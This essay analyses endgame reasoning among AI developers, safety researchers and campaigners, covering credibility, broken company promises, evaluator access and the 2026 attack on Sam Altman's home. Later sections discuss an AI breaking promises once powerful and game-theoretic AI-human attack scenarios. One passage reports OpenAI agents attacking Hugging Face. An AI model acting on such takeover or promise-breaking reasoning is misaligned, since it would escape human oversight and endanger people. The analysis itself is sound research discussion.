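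In both RAND's model and the post, AGI arrives only once. They differ on whether a rival could notice a betrayal and respond before then. A round in effect lasts as long as a rival needs to notice and respond. In the example with a gain of 20 and a c of 10, the agreement holds if the chance of AGI arriving before the rival notices is below one half. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each month, the rival has about 13 months to notice. If a secret sprint raised the monthly chance to 20%, the rival would have about three. Whether the race has one round or many therefore depends largely on how well each side can see what the other is doing.

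The post makes a similar point about nuclear weapons. Nuclear powers could retaliate after an attack, detect one another's tests, and spend decades building the institutions that restrained them. A country that lost the race to AGI might have no way to retaliate, and AI development is much harder to detect.

The number of rounds matters less as c grows. If c is larger than the gain from accelerating, an agreement can hold even in a single round, as long as each side trusts the other to keep it. So the more governments fear AI, the less their agreement depends on expecting to deal with each other again.

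### Borrowing from the future in an emergency

Individuals who expect a catastrophe soon face a similar question about how much of their future to give up to prevent it. Salamon (2022), in *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?*, describes people who put parts of normal life on hold because they see AI risk as an emergency. She argues that the right response depends on the time-scale and on how well you know what to do. Skipping a night's sleep may help with a problem that has to be solved in five hours, but someone who wants to do as much as possible over the next year will probably do better to sleep. Someone who will lose their home unless they pay the mortgage may be right to work long hours at a mind-numbing job, but someone who doesn't know how to solve a problem should usually protect their general abilities, even if the problem is urgent.

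Salamon thinks the greatest danger from AI could come within a couple of years or in more than thirty. She recommends building resources that would help in many different futures, partly because of this uncertainty but more because she believes nobody has an accurate map of how to make AI safe. The first resource on her list is accurate trust in one another's words. The second is integrity, which she describes as being able to reason, tell the truth and do what matters despite pain or fear. The essay is mainly about burnout, but its argument also applies to lying, since people who lie for the cause may lose credibility they need later.

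Someone confident of a two-year horizon can use both of Salamon's principles against her. Much of what she recommends, such as deep scientific knowledge and practice at running projects, takes years to build, so a person with two years left should not start a physics degree. They would also have little time to benefit from keeping their options open, because general abilities are valuable largely for meeting needs that become clear later. Perhaps nobody has a map for AI risk as a whole, but a campaigner can have a good one for a vote next month. Salamon herself allows that people with a better plan than most may have more reason to work at the expense of their long-term abilities. On this view, a campaigner should use up credibility while it can still change something, even on a claim that goes beyond the evidence.

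The objection works well for resources that are slow to build, and it gives a good reason not to spend two years cultivating the trust of people whose help will never matter. But existing trust is useful immediately, because an official who already believes a researcher can act on a warning tomorrow. If the researcher loses that trust in the third month, the remaining time may be too short to win it back. A short horizon therefore makes new trust less worth building and existing trust harder to replace. Two years is also a long emergency by the standard of Salamon's sleep example.

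The objection is still strong for a campaigner who believes that next month's vote will settle everything, thinks they know exactly what has to be done, and expects to need nobody's trust afterwards. But they would have to be right that the vote is decisive, that lying will change the result, and that nobody will expose the lie in time. Few people working on AI risk have good grounds for being that sure.

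A researcher who sincerely expects a catastrophe within two years is justified in risking her reputation by saying so publicly, even if most of her colleagues think the idea is absurd. If the two years pass without a catastrophe, people may take her less seriously, but she won't have deceived anyone.

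## Whether researchers, funders and campaigners behave as if the end were near

If endgame reasoning drives how people in AI safety behave, those with the shortest timelines would exaggerate more, conceal more and break more commitments than colleagues who are just as worried but expect to have decades left.

Under the remaining-months rule, the difference should show mainly among the few people who are almost certain of an early end.

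Expecting a catastrophe soon could encourage candour as well as lying, because people lose standing for unpopular truths as well as for lies. Suppose a researcher's colleagues would trust her 5% less for the rest of her career if she said in public that AI may soon kill everyone. If she expects to work for another 240 months, she would lose the equivalent of 12 months of trust. If she sees a 90% chance of catastrophe at month 24, her expected loss is about two months. A short future therefore reduces the penalty for blunt honesty in the same proportion as the penalty for lying. Politicians with no election ahead can likewise stop hiding their real views. Someone who starts making startling claims after coming to expect catastrophe sooner may be exaggerating, or may be saying for the first time what they already thought.

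### Hiding one's views to keep influence

The most direct accusation of dishonesty in AI safety is that people understate the danger. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran the AI company Conjecture at the time and wanted all progress towards AGI to stop, made this accusation in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023). They wrote that too many of the people they had talked to agreed with them in private but would not say so in public. By their account, these people thought a stop was infeasible and that they should advocate something feasible instead. They expected that stating an extreme belief would make others take the feasible proposal less seriously, so they chose their words tactically while avoiding outright lies.

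The main example was the responsible scaling policy, in which an AI company promises to match its safeguards to its models' abilities. Leahy and Alfour alleged that many safety advocates praised these policies much more loudly than they voiced their belief that development should stop. As a result, people outside the field told the pair that they held a minority view.

According to Leahy and Alfour, the people they accuse of concealment wanted to gain influence, keep their ties with AI companies and seem reasonable to politicians. All of these aims depend on future benefits. An adviser who avoids alarming an official today so that the official will listen next year expects next year to matter. Endgame reasoning predicts that people will use up their credibility while they can, but the alleged concealment was meant to protect it.

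A selfish person who expects an imminent catastrophe but hides that forecast behaves just like a cautious adviser until he exploits the trust he has gained. But Leahy and Alfour describe nobody doing this. They complain that people who play politics gain influence as AGI gets closer. If they are right, these people act as though they had more time than they privately expect.

People also disagree about whether this conduct amounts to lying. Leahy and Alfour say that hiding a belief is lying if it predictably leaves others believing something false, whatever the intention. In the most upvoted reply on the forum where the essay appeared, a reader agreed that such conduct is misleading but objected that few people would call it a lie. The reader also defended campaigning for a second-best policy, arguing that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because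 it is more likely to pass, provided they don't misstate their preference elsewhere. Another reader replied that the objection was about style, not substance.

The minimum-wage example works because most listeners understand that a campaigner may want more than they ask for. But an official who hears an expert praise a scaling policy may well conclude that the expert thinks it is enough. The expert has done little harm if, when asked, she says she would rather stop development altogether, but if she dodges the question, she is deliberately maintaining a false impression. Leahy and Alfour say that most of the people they challenged fumbled for an answer, which would mean they were dodging.

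However, the evidence consists of private conversations. Leahy and Alfour don't say how many people they spoke to or what share hid their views. They were also campaigning for a stop, so they had a motive to mistake disagreement for cowardice. They add that some people who said they wanted a stop turned out to want the race to continue. Those people may have misled Leahy and Alfour in private, to please them, rather than misleading the public.

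Leahy and Alfour call the silence a defection, because everyone who keeps quiet makes it harder for others to speak. Suppose an advocate who calls for a stop loses 6 units of standing if nobody else does so, and 1 unit less for each colleague who does. An advocate who values speaking out at 2.5 units will then stay quiet until at least four others have spoken. Leahy and Alfour's remedy was for respected institutions to go first. They imagined a press release in which the Alignment Research Center, a research group, and Open Philanthropy, a large funder, said there was more than a 10% chance everyone would die unless progress stopped. Safety staff at AI companies would then repeat the message, and company leaders who agreed would follow.

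Leahy and Alfour accept that people who speak out will suffer in the short term. They think honest people who coordinate could delay AGI longer than any scaling policy would, so their case for honesty depends partly on a later benefit. They also argue on moral grounds, regardless of any benefit, that people should be honest even if they believe honesty raises the chance of doom.

Nate Soares made a similar appeal in his 2025 essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. In an online argument about whether people who work at AI companies are evil, one Anthropic employee said they worked on making models more capable. They thought this reduced the risk of extinction on balance, but saw about a 25% chance that it was a horrible mistake. They suggested that critics instead condemn specific acts, such as companies going back on commitments or people making cowardly statements to win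 favour. Others replied that ignorance of the consequences does not excuse people who have already heard the arguments.

The employee's distinction is the right one for testing endgame reasoning. A person who fears catastrophe and builds AI anyway may have broken no promise and told no lie, though they look like a defector to someone who wants AI development to stop. Counting such people as evidence of a last-period effect would confuse a disagreement about strategy with a betrayal of trust.

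### FTX and the question of motive

The collapse of FTX prompted the claim that if catastrophe is near, a wrongdoer is less likely to be caught before it comes. In November 2023 a New York jury convicted the exchange's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud and conspiracy, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Bankman-Fried had funded work on AI risk, but that does not show that he expected the world to end before anyone checked the accounts, or that he acted on such a belief.

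The best-known testimony about Sam Bankman-Fried's thinking concerns his ethics and his attitude to risk, not a belief that the end was near. Caroline Ellison, who had run his trading firm, Alameda Research, told the jury that he was a utilitarian who did not think rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" could be justified on utilitarian grounds. She also testified that he would be happy to flip a coin that destroyed the world on tails, as long as heads made it more than twice as good. Ellison had pleaded guilty and was cooperating with prosecutors, so she had a reason to say what helped them. Bankman-Fried denied defrauding anyone.

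A willingness to take bets like that is enough to make someone careless with their reputation, even if they expect no catastrophe. Suppose a coin flip multiplies what you have by 2.1 on heads and leaves you with nothing on tails. Each flip raises the average outcome by 5%, so a person who cares only about the average will keep flipping. After ten flips the average has risen by 63%, but the chance of having anything left is about one in a thousand. Someone who treats trust the same way will risk all of it for a large enough gain, however long they expect the world to last.

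Ellison's account of the fraud also fits endgame reasoning badly. When lenders called in their loans to Alameda in 2022, the firm repaid them with FTX customers' money, and she sent them misleading balance sheets. People who thought their lenders' trust would soon be worthless would hardly have bothered to keep it.

The prospect of bankruptcy may have played a part. A firm close to bankruptcy has little left to lose, so its managers may gamble with other people's money in the hope of recovering. That would be a last-period effect, but it would come from the expected end of the company, and managers who have never thought about AI face the same temptation.

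FTX opened in 2019 and collapsed about three and a half years later, long before the end that the forum debate had in mind.

### The response to the attack on Sam Altman's home

In April 2026, campaign groups had to decide quickly how much they valued their reputations. In the early hours of 10 April, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Nobody was hurt, and police soon arrested a 20-year-old Texan outside the company's headquarters.

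The U.S. Attorney's Office alleges in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that a Texas man travelled to San Francisco to kill OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and carried a document calling for the killing of AI executives. The charges are unproven. He has pleaded not guilty to state charges that include attempted murder (Associated Press, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*, 2026), and his lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis. In July a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). Court filings quote him warning of "impending extinction", but one defendant whose state of mind is in dispute is no evidence of how people with short timelines behave.

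The groups, by contrast, reacted similarly and within days. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, condemned the attack the same day in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). PauseAI, which wants to pause the development of advanced AI, had to explain a closer connection, because the accused had joined its public server on the chat platform Discord about two years earlier.

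PauseAI had responded by 12 April with its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), which condemned all violence and listed what the group knew of the suspect's involvement. He had posted 34 messages, none containing an explicit call to violence, though moderators had warned him about one. He had held no role in the group, attended no events and joined no campaigns. PauseAI banned him after the attack.

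Stop AI, a separate group that wants to halt advanced AI altogether, made its own disclosure four days after the attack. Clare Duffy reported for CNN, in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, that the accused had asked on the group's forum whether talking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI said he stopped posting after being told it would. The group also said it had removed its co-founders after they made provocative statements about violence the year before.

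The groups had good reason to respond quickly. The Decoder, in *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026), first described the accused as apparently a follower of PauseAI, then added the group's denial in a second update the same day. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, was on her way to Washington to prepare a peaceful demonstration and meet members of Congress. She told Fortune (2026) that people were asking her about the attack when she landed. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said some criticism of AI was irresponsible and had consequences. His colleague Jason Wolfe publicly objected to lumping all critics together, but later said Lehane's full remarks had given him a different impression.

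A group that expected to need nobody's trust would not have cared about any of this, and might even have welcomed the attack. Doug McAdam, a sociologist at Stanford, told CNN that radical outbursts can make a movement's moderates more credible, and that this movement was gaining visibility and leverage even as people criticised its fringe. A campaigner who thought only of the next few months could have kept quiet and benefited from the attention.

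The people who cheered online were mostly users of X, Reddit and Instagram with no organisation to protect. They probably differed from the campaigners in other ways as well, so this doesn't show that they felt free to cheer because they had no reputation at stake. Mowshowitz writes in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that the most frightening comments he saw came from the general public, for reasons that had nothing to do with extinction.

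Condemning an attack is weak evidence of how much these groups valued trust, because a group that privately approved of it would probably have condemned it too. Acts that could harm the group itself are better evidence. In November 2025, Stop AI warned security staff at the large American AI companies about a man associated with the group who had gone missing, although it knew of no specific threat. To prevent possible harm, it gave its opponents an embarrassing fact about itself. After the Altman attack, a PauseAI moderator began deleting the accused's messages, as the group usually does when it bans someone, but stopped when the group realised that investigators might need them. PauseAI then disclosed the deletions, which it could have tried to keep quiet.

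These acts show that the groups expected their credibility to matter for some time. They don't show whether the groups would have acted differently if it hadn't mattered, since prudence and integrity called for the same response. The groups appeal to both. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* calls such attacks contrary to the group's aims but, "more to the point", morally wrong. Mowshowitz similarly writes that violence would be immoral even if it worked. He thinks opponents of violence talk about its ineffectiveness so often because almost everyone already accepts that it is wrong.

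Mowshowitz also thinks that some campaigners should tone down their language, even where they believe it is accurate. He asks them to stop calling people at AI companies murderers, or saying that violence is inevitable if those companies aren't stopped. This is in tension with Leahy and Alfour's demand that people say publicly what they believe. Campaigners could do both if they were candid about the size of the danger and the policy they want, but restrained in how they describe opponents. For example, they could say that a company's work may kill everyone without calling its staff murderers.

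### A study that could link timelines to conduct

The prediction is about how people who expect a catastrophe soon differ from otherwise similar people who expect it later, and none of these cases compares the two groups. A study could do so by recording each person's beliefs and conduct.

Researchers could ask several hundred people in AI safety, in confidence, how likely they think a catastrophe is in each of the next 30 years. They would ask about catastrophe rather than AGI because two people who expect AGI on the same date may disagree about whether it will be dangerous. From the answers, they would calculate each participant's expected number of months remaining before a catastrophe. Over the next two years, they would record conduct they could check without relying on anyone's opinion, such as missed reports to funders, broken promises to share data and results that others failed to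 reproduce. They would also compare participants' public estimates with their confidential ones, since a higher public estimate would suggest exaggeration and a lower one would suggest concealment.

The most useful comparison would be between people who think a catastrophe equally likely but expect it at different times. For example, one group might see a 50% chance within 3 years and the other a 50% chance spread over 30 years. If the first group broke more commitments, concern about AI couldn't be the reason, because both groups share it. The groups would also need to be similar in age, seniority and employer, since younger people may have both shorter timelines and less of a reputation to lose.

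The study would be difficult because the field is so small. If 10% of people with long timelines and 15% of those with short timelines broke a commitment, the study would need about 680 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual statistical standard. If 30% of those with short timelines broke one, about 60 in each group would be enough. A modest study could therefore detect a large effect among people who are nearly certain of an early end, but would probably miss the small effect that the remaining-months rule predicts for everyone else.

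Forecasts change, so it would help to follow people over time and compare how they behave before and after new evidence suddenly shortens their timelines. Someone who had always been careless with deadlines would then not count as evidence of a last-period effect.

An experiment could separate the fear of exposure from integrity. Participants would roll a die on a computer that records the result, then report the roll and receive $10 for each point they claim, so they could earn up to $50 more by lying. The organisers would tell half the participants that in one month they would publish the names of anyone who lied, and the other half that they would do so in five years.

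Almost everyone expects the world to exist in a month, so the early date should deter people with short and long timelines about equally. If publication is set for the later date, someone who sees a 90% chance of catastrophe within two years, and little risk after that, thinks there is only about a 10% chance that the list of names will appear. For someone who sees a 20% chance of catastrophe, the figure is about 80%. If endgame reasoning affects conduct, postponing publication should increase lying much more in the first group than in the second. If people with short timelines lied more whichever date they faced, the cause would have to be something other than losing later payoffs. If postponement made no difference to them, either integrity or the small stakes could explain it, and the organisers would have to raise the reward to tell which.

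Participants might misstate when they expect a catastrophe, and those inclined to cheat would have the most reason to do so. The organisers could check by offering them a choice between money now and more money in five years, much as economists did with Harold Camping's followers. Ignoring ordinary impatience, someone who sees a 90% chance of catastrophe before the payment date should want about $100 then to give up $10 today, while someone who sees a 20% chance should accept $12.50.

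## Promises that fall due at the end

Some promises are easy to keep for years and then become very hard. A company that promises to stop competing when a rival is about to build AGI gives up nothing while AGI is far away. Once a rival is about to build it, the company has to give up the most valuable thing it has ever had a chance to gain, and anyone who would punish it for refusing has little time left to do so.

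The remaining-months rule shows how a shrinking penalty and a growing temptation combine. Suppose a company that broke its word would lose 5 units a month in customers, staff and goodwill until AGI arrived, after which nobody could hold it to account. Breaking its word would gain it a lead worth 40 units when AGI is 30 months away and 100 units when it is 10 months away. At 30 months, it would gain 40 and lose 150, so even a selfish company would keep the promise. At 10 months, it would gain 100 and lose 50, so a selfish company would break it. Even if the lead stayed at 40 units, a selfish company would break the promise once AGI was less than about eight months away.

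Rivals can do this calculation too, so they have little reason to rely on such a promise. The company can also see the problem coming and, unlike players in a prisoner's dilemma, can openly withdraw the promise while it is still easy to keep. That will probably anger people less than breaking it later. Endgame reasoning should therefore lead companies to rewrite these promises more often than break them.

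But companies also rewrite promises because they fear rivals that have promised nothing. A company with that motive should keep its promise if its rivals are bound by the same one, and should ask for rules that bind them. A company that breaks its promise only because little time is left to punish it would do so whatever its rivals had promised.

### OpenAI's clause about the last two years

In its Charter, OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development would become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It therefore promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

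OpenAI published the Charter in April 2018, and the clause was still on its website in August 2026. *Our principles*, a newer statement by Altman (2026), omits the clause, which led Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, to report that the company would no longer step aside. But Altman did not withdraw the Charter. He wrote that he expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That commitment is weaker, because it has no trigger and no duty to stop competing. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that scrutinises OpenAI's change of corporate structure, lists the clause among the commitments that survived that change.

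The Charter's clause on assisting a rival leaves OpenAI to judge whether the rival is close to AGI, safety-minded and ahead. Forecasts of when the industry will reach AGI don't settle whether the suggested trigger has been met, because the clause concerns the chances of a single project. The clause also lapses if OpenAI reaches AGI first, so if its leaders believe they already have, they will see no rival to assist. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, a critical commentary, quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcoming the "AGI era" at a product launch in September 2026 and saying he personally thought "we're there". The commentary objects that OpenAI had not shown that its new model met the Charter's definition of AGI, which requires systems to outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

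A rival would find it hard to sue over a promise made to nobody in particular. The attorneys general of California and Delaware are in a better position to act, because they attached conditions when they allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), the most important of the 20 concessions they won requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety and security. An attorney general could argue that refusing to step aside is such a decision. In Delaware News (2025), Delaware's attorney general described holding OpenAI to its responsibilities as an ongoing duty.

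California has since shown that it will sue before any end arrives. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the state sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what its attorney general called 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The most notorious was that summer's attack by OpenAI's own agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A suit over the Charter clause would start much later, because nobody could bring it until OpenAI had refused to help a rival that was already within about two years of AGI, and court cases often take longer than two years.

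OpenAI hasn't clearly broken the clause, but its newer principles leave it out. Competition explains the omission well. OpenAI gave up little by making the promise in 2018, when it was a small non-profit laboratory. By April 2026, investors valued its rival Anthropic at $800 billion, about the same as OpenAI. If OpenAI expected AGI soon, it would give up even more by keeping the clause, but it would have reason to play the clause down even if it thought AGI was 20 years away.

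OpenAI had another promise tied to AGI, this time with a partner, Microsoft, that could enforce it. For years, their agreement provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), a software developer who traced the clause's wording over the years, found that it appeared to end on 27 April 2026. OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft now run through 2030 regardless of technical progress. With billions of dollars at stake and no agreed way to recognise AGI, the two companies replaced the AGI condition with a fixed date before they could end up in a dispute over it.

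### The pause that Anthropic stopped promising

Anthropic's responsible scaling policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in effect from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

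That condition points to competition as the motive. A company planning to exploit the last months before AGI would gain from continuing whether it was ahead or behind, so it would have no use for a policy that distinguishes between the two. But the timing also fits the mechanism described above, because Anthropic withdrew the pledge as its models were approaching the thresholds in its policy. It did so openly, so customers, staff and journalists could punish it immediately, and some critics did object. Nobody outside the company could legally enforce the policy, which Anthropic had written and could rewrite.

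Later evidence shows how soon the question might have become pressing. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought that Anthropic had passed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold. A company that judges for itself whether it has reached a threshold can put off a burdensome promise without openly breaking it, though an outside reviewer makes that harder.

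Both leading companies have since paused training without having promised to. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he attributed the delay to a need for stronger safeguards and denied that an incident had caused it. On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* described the company's September pause in training its most capable models as having come "at a real competitive cost".

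A firm that acted on endgame reasoning would not slow down when it believed the prize was close, but these pauses are only modest evidence that the companies don't reason this way. Six weeks is short, Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, and OpenAI paused after a summer of embarrassing incidents. Anthropic had also raised $81.3 billion on the stock market less than two weeks before its announcement. It will need its new shareholders' trust for years, although they may dislike a longer pause.

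The two companies' requests fit the competition explanation. Amodei wrote that only law could ensure widespread compliance, and OpenAI called for shared standards so that cautious developers would not fall behind. Companies that fear being overtaken should want such rules. But the requests are easy to make, and fear of being overtaken is a more respectable explanation for dropping a promise than a wish to win. Outsiders would learn more from how a company behaves once a law binds its rivals.

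In the November statement, OpenAI also made a promise of its own that would fall due at the end. It wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that takes control of the future away from people. If OpenAI broke that promise, no one would have enough control left to punish it, so any penalty would have to come earlier, for the steps that led to the breach.

### The evaluator pledges and the White House accord

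On 12 September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same kind of access as employees. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These promises concern the dangers of the final stage, but they fell due within weeks, so the public can already compare what each company delivered.

| | Anthropic, from 15 October | OpenAI, from 16 November |
|---|---|---|
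| Who | Six staff of METR, with other organisations in separate roles | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Models, data, records and staff selected for each assessment |
| Publication | No prior approval, with limited redactions | Apollo may publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

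Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describe Anthropic's arrangements, and *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes OpenAI's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers said that OpenAI had fallen far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects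 to deepen the arrangements.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He also notes that OpenAI presented it as honouring the White House accord and did not mention the September pledge. A company that has made both a strong promise and a weak one can cite the weak one when it falls short of the strong one.

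The two companies are racing each other and both expect AGI soon, so neither competition nor a short horizon explains this difference on its own. OpenAI had a reason for caution that Anthropic lacked. California sued it in the same week, and lawyers could use whatever its staff told an outsider. The companies' leaders may also have differed in how much they wanted the evaluators there.

Competition explains why evaluators can't publish everything. Before the September pledge, METR began studying, at Anthropic's invitation, how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports the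 reply of Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show rivals how to achieve it.

METR could at least tell readers that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them. Apollo has similar rights at OpenAI, including the right to say when the company refuses to confirm something. An evaluator with such rights can reveal that a company is hiding something without disclosing what it is, and customers, courts and legislators can respond while they still have power over the company.

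Evaluators also have future relationships to protect. METR now depends on both companies for access, so it has a reason to avoid offending them, which grows stronger the longer it expects to work with them. Anthropic requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Mowshowitz relays a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

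The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, is easier to satisfy. The companies voluntarily agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord has no legal force. The federal government could still quickly punish a company that ignored it. When Anthropic refused to give the administration unrestricted military use of its AI in February 2026, the government labelled the company a supply chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its models. But that penalty was for refusing the government something it wanted, and a government that also wants fast progress may not punish a company for neglecting safety. Because the main American rivals all signed, none can easily blame the others for its own breach, though they can still blame developers abroad.

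### Would an AI keep its promise?

An AI that is still weak enough for people to switch off might promise to treat them well once it is powerful. The promise would fall due when people could no longer punish the AI for breaking it, so this is a purer form of the companies' problem.

On the If Anyone Builds It site, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a laboratory negotiating with an AI it has built. A reckless competitor is two months from creating a superintelligence that would kill everyone and destroy the first AI, so the AI badly wants a deal. They argue that people still shouldn't accept, because an AI with a strong reason to make a promise may have no reason to keep it. Once it is a superintelligence, it loses nothing by breaking its word. They also don't expect it to value honesty for its own sake. If human honour evolved as a shortcut for protecting a reputation, training is unlikely to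 produce the same shortcut in an AI, because it works very differently from evolution.

Even an AI that could bind itself to a promise would have trouble proving it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare people deciding whether to trust an AI to a buyer offered a used car for $8,000. The car is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't, so the buyer should buy it only if they are more than 80% sure it works. Needing a car badly doesn't make the seller more honest, and sellers who can tell which buyers know nothing about cars will offer them the broken ones. A weaker AI may also promise in good faith and then change as it becomes more capable, much as adults don't feel bound by what they promised at age four.

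Researchers have described one way to cooperate when there is no later round. They wrote programs that could read each other's code before playing a single prisoner's dilemma. One program, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Any two versions of FairBot cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages. This works because each program can check the other's decision in advance, and people can't yet check an AI's decisions that way.

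The argument is strongest for an AI that needs nothing from anyone. An AI that still needs something from others can lose by breaking a deal, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker systems may keep their deals. They predict that a trained sense of honour would not survive the step to superintelligence, but no one can test this yet.

### Why keeping faith with AI systems might pay

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, focus on the period before that point. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they consider an AI with goals of its own that is powerful enough to attack people but not certain to win. People and the AI can each attack or leave the other alone. The payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma multiplied by a thousand, with attacking as defection, so both sides attack. Repeating the game can't help, because a successful attack leaves the victim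 unable to retaliate.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving such AIs rights to own property and make contracts, so that they and people can gain from many small exchanges. If these exchanges are worth G in total to each side and an attack by either would end them, leaving the other alone is worth 3,000 + G, compared with 5,000 for attacking. Peace therefore becomes stable once G is above 2,000. But mutual attack remains stable, because an AI that expects an attack still does best to attack first.

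This expresses the disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares as one number. As an AI becomes able to do without people, G shrinks, and a better chance of winning makes an attack more attractive. The rights Salib and Goldstein propose could keep the peace for a time, perhaps long enough for people to learn how to make AI safe. If an AI passes through the middle stage in months, the rights would achieve little.

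The AI must also believe that people will respect its rights. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden (2025) argues that people should be able to make credible offers to an AI whose goals conflict with theirs, such as a reward for revealing its goals. But an AI can check little of what people tell it. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* explains that developers control much of what an AI sees and routinely lie to it in safety tests, so the AI might mistake a real offer for another test.

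Such doubt can lead an AI to refuse an offer it would otherwise accept. Suppose an AI sees a 10% chance of seizing resources it values at 100, so the attempt is worth 10 to it. People offer it 20 to cooperate. If it thinks the offer has a 60% chance of being genuine, the offer is worth 12 and it should accept. If years of deception have reduced that chance to 30%, the offer is worth 6 and it should refuse. Honesty in earlier dealings therefore has a benefit that appears only when people need the AI to believe them.

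Finnveden suggests that companies publish a policy stating when they will be honest with AI systems. Such a policy can still allow tests. In *Being honest with AIs*, he proposes telling an AI that some of what it has seen on a topic is false, without saying which parts. He thinks that, once told this, the AI is no longer being deceived, and that its uncertainty about which parts are false would keep most of the benefit of the tests.

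Promises of compensation are harder to make credible. *Being honest with AIs* discusses a possible promise to share the benefits with any AI that knowingly acts in people's interest at its own expense. According to the post, a company would have to cap the payment, since it could hardly repay an AI for giving up an 80% chance of taking over the world. One reader doubted that goodwill was enough when the stakes are high, and compared relying on the promise to lending friends a million dollars without a contract.

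People who promise an AI a reward for its help also face a last round, because they would owe the reward after the AI had helped them, when they no longer needed it and could delete it. If a company expects to build more AI systems, it has a reason to keep its promise, since later systems may learn how it treated earlier ones and be less willing to make deals if it broke its promises. That reason disappears if the company thinks it is building its last generation before a superintelligence, which is when a deal would matter most.

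### Language models with a short future

Researchers have begun to test whether AI systems respond to how long an interaction is likely to last. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, alongside classic strategies such as tit for tat. The models included GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. Payne and Alloui-Cros varied the chance that a match would end after each round, with values such as 10%, 25% and 75%. At 75%, the chance of another round is only 25%, well below the usual 50% threshold for sustaining cooperation, so a calculating player should defect.

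Google's models behaved most like that player, exploiting cooperative opponents and punishing those that defected. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even in hostile tournaments, where they did very badly as a result, and Anthropic's model was the quickest to cooperate again after a betrayal. The models also wrote nearly 32,000 explanations of their moves. In many of these, they discussed how long the match was likely to last, and Payne and Alloui-Cros found that this reasoning influenced their choices.

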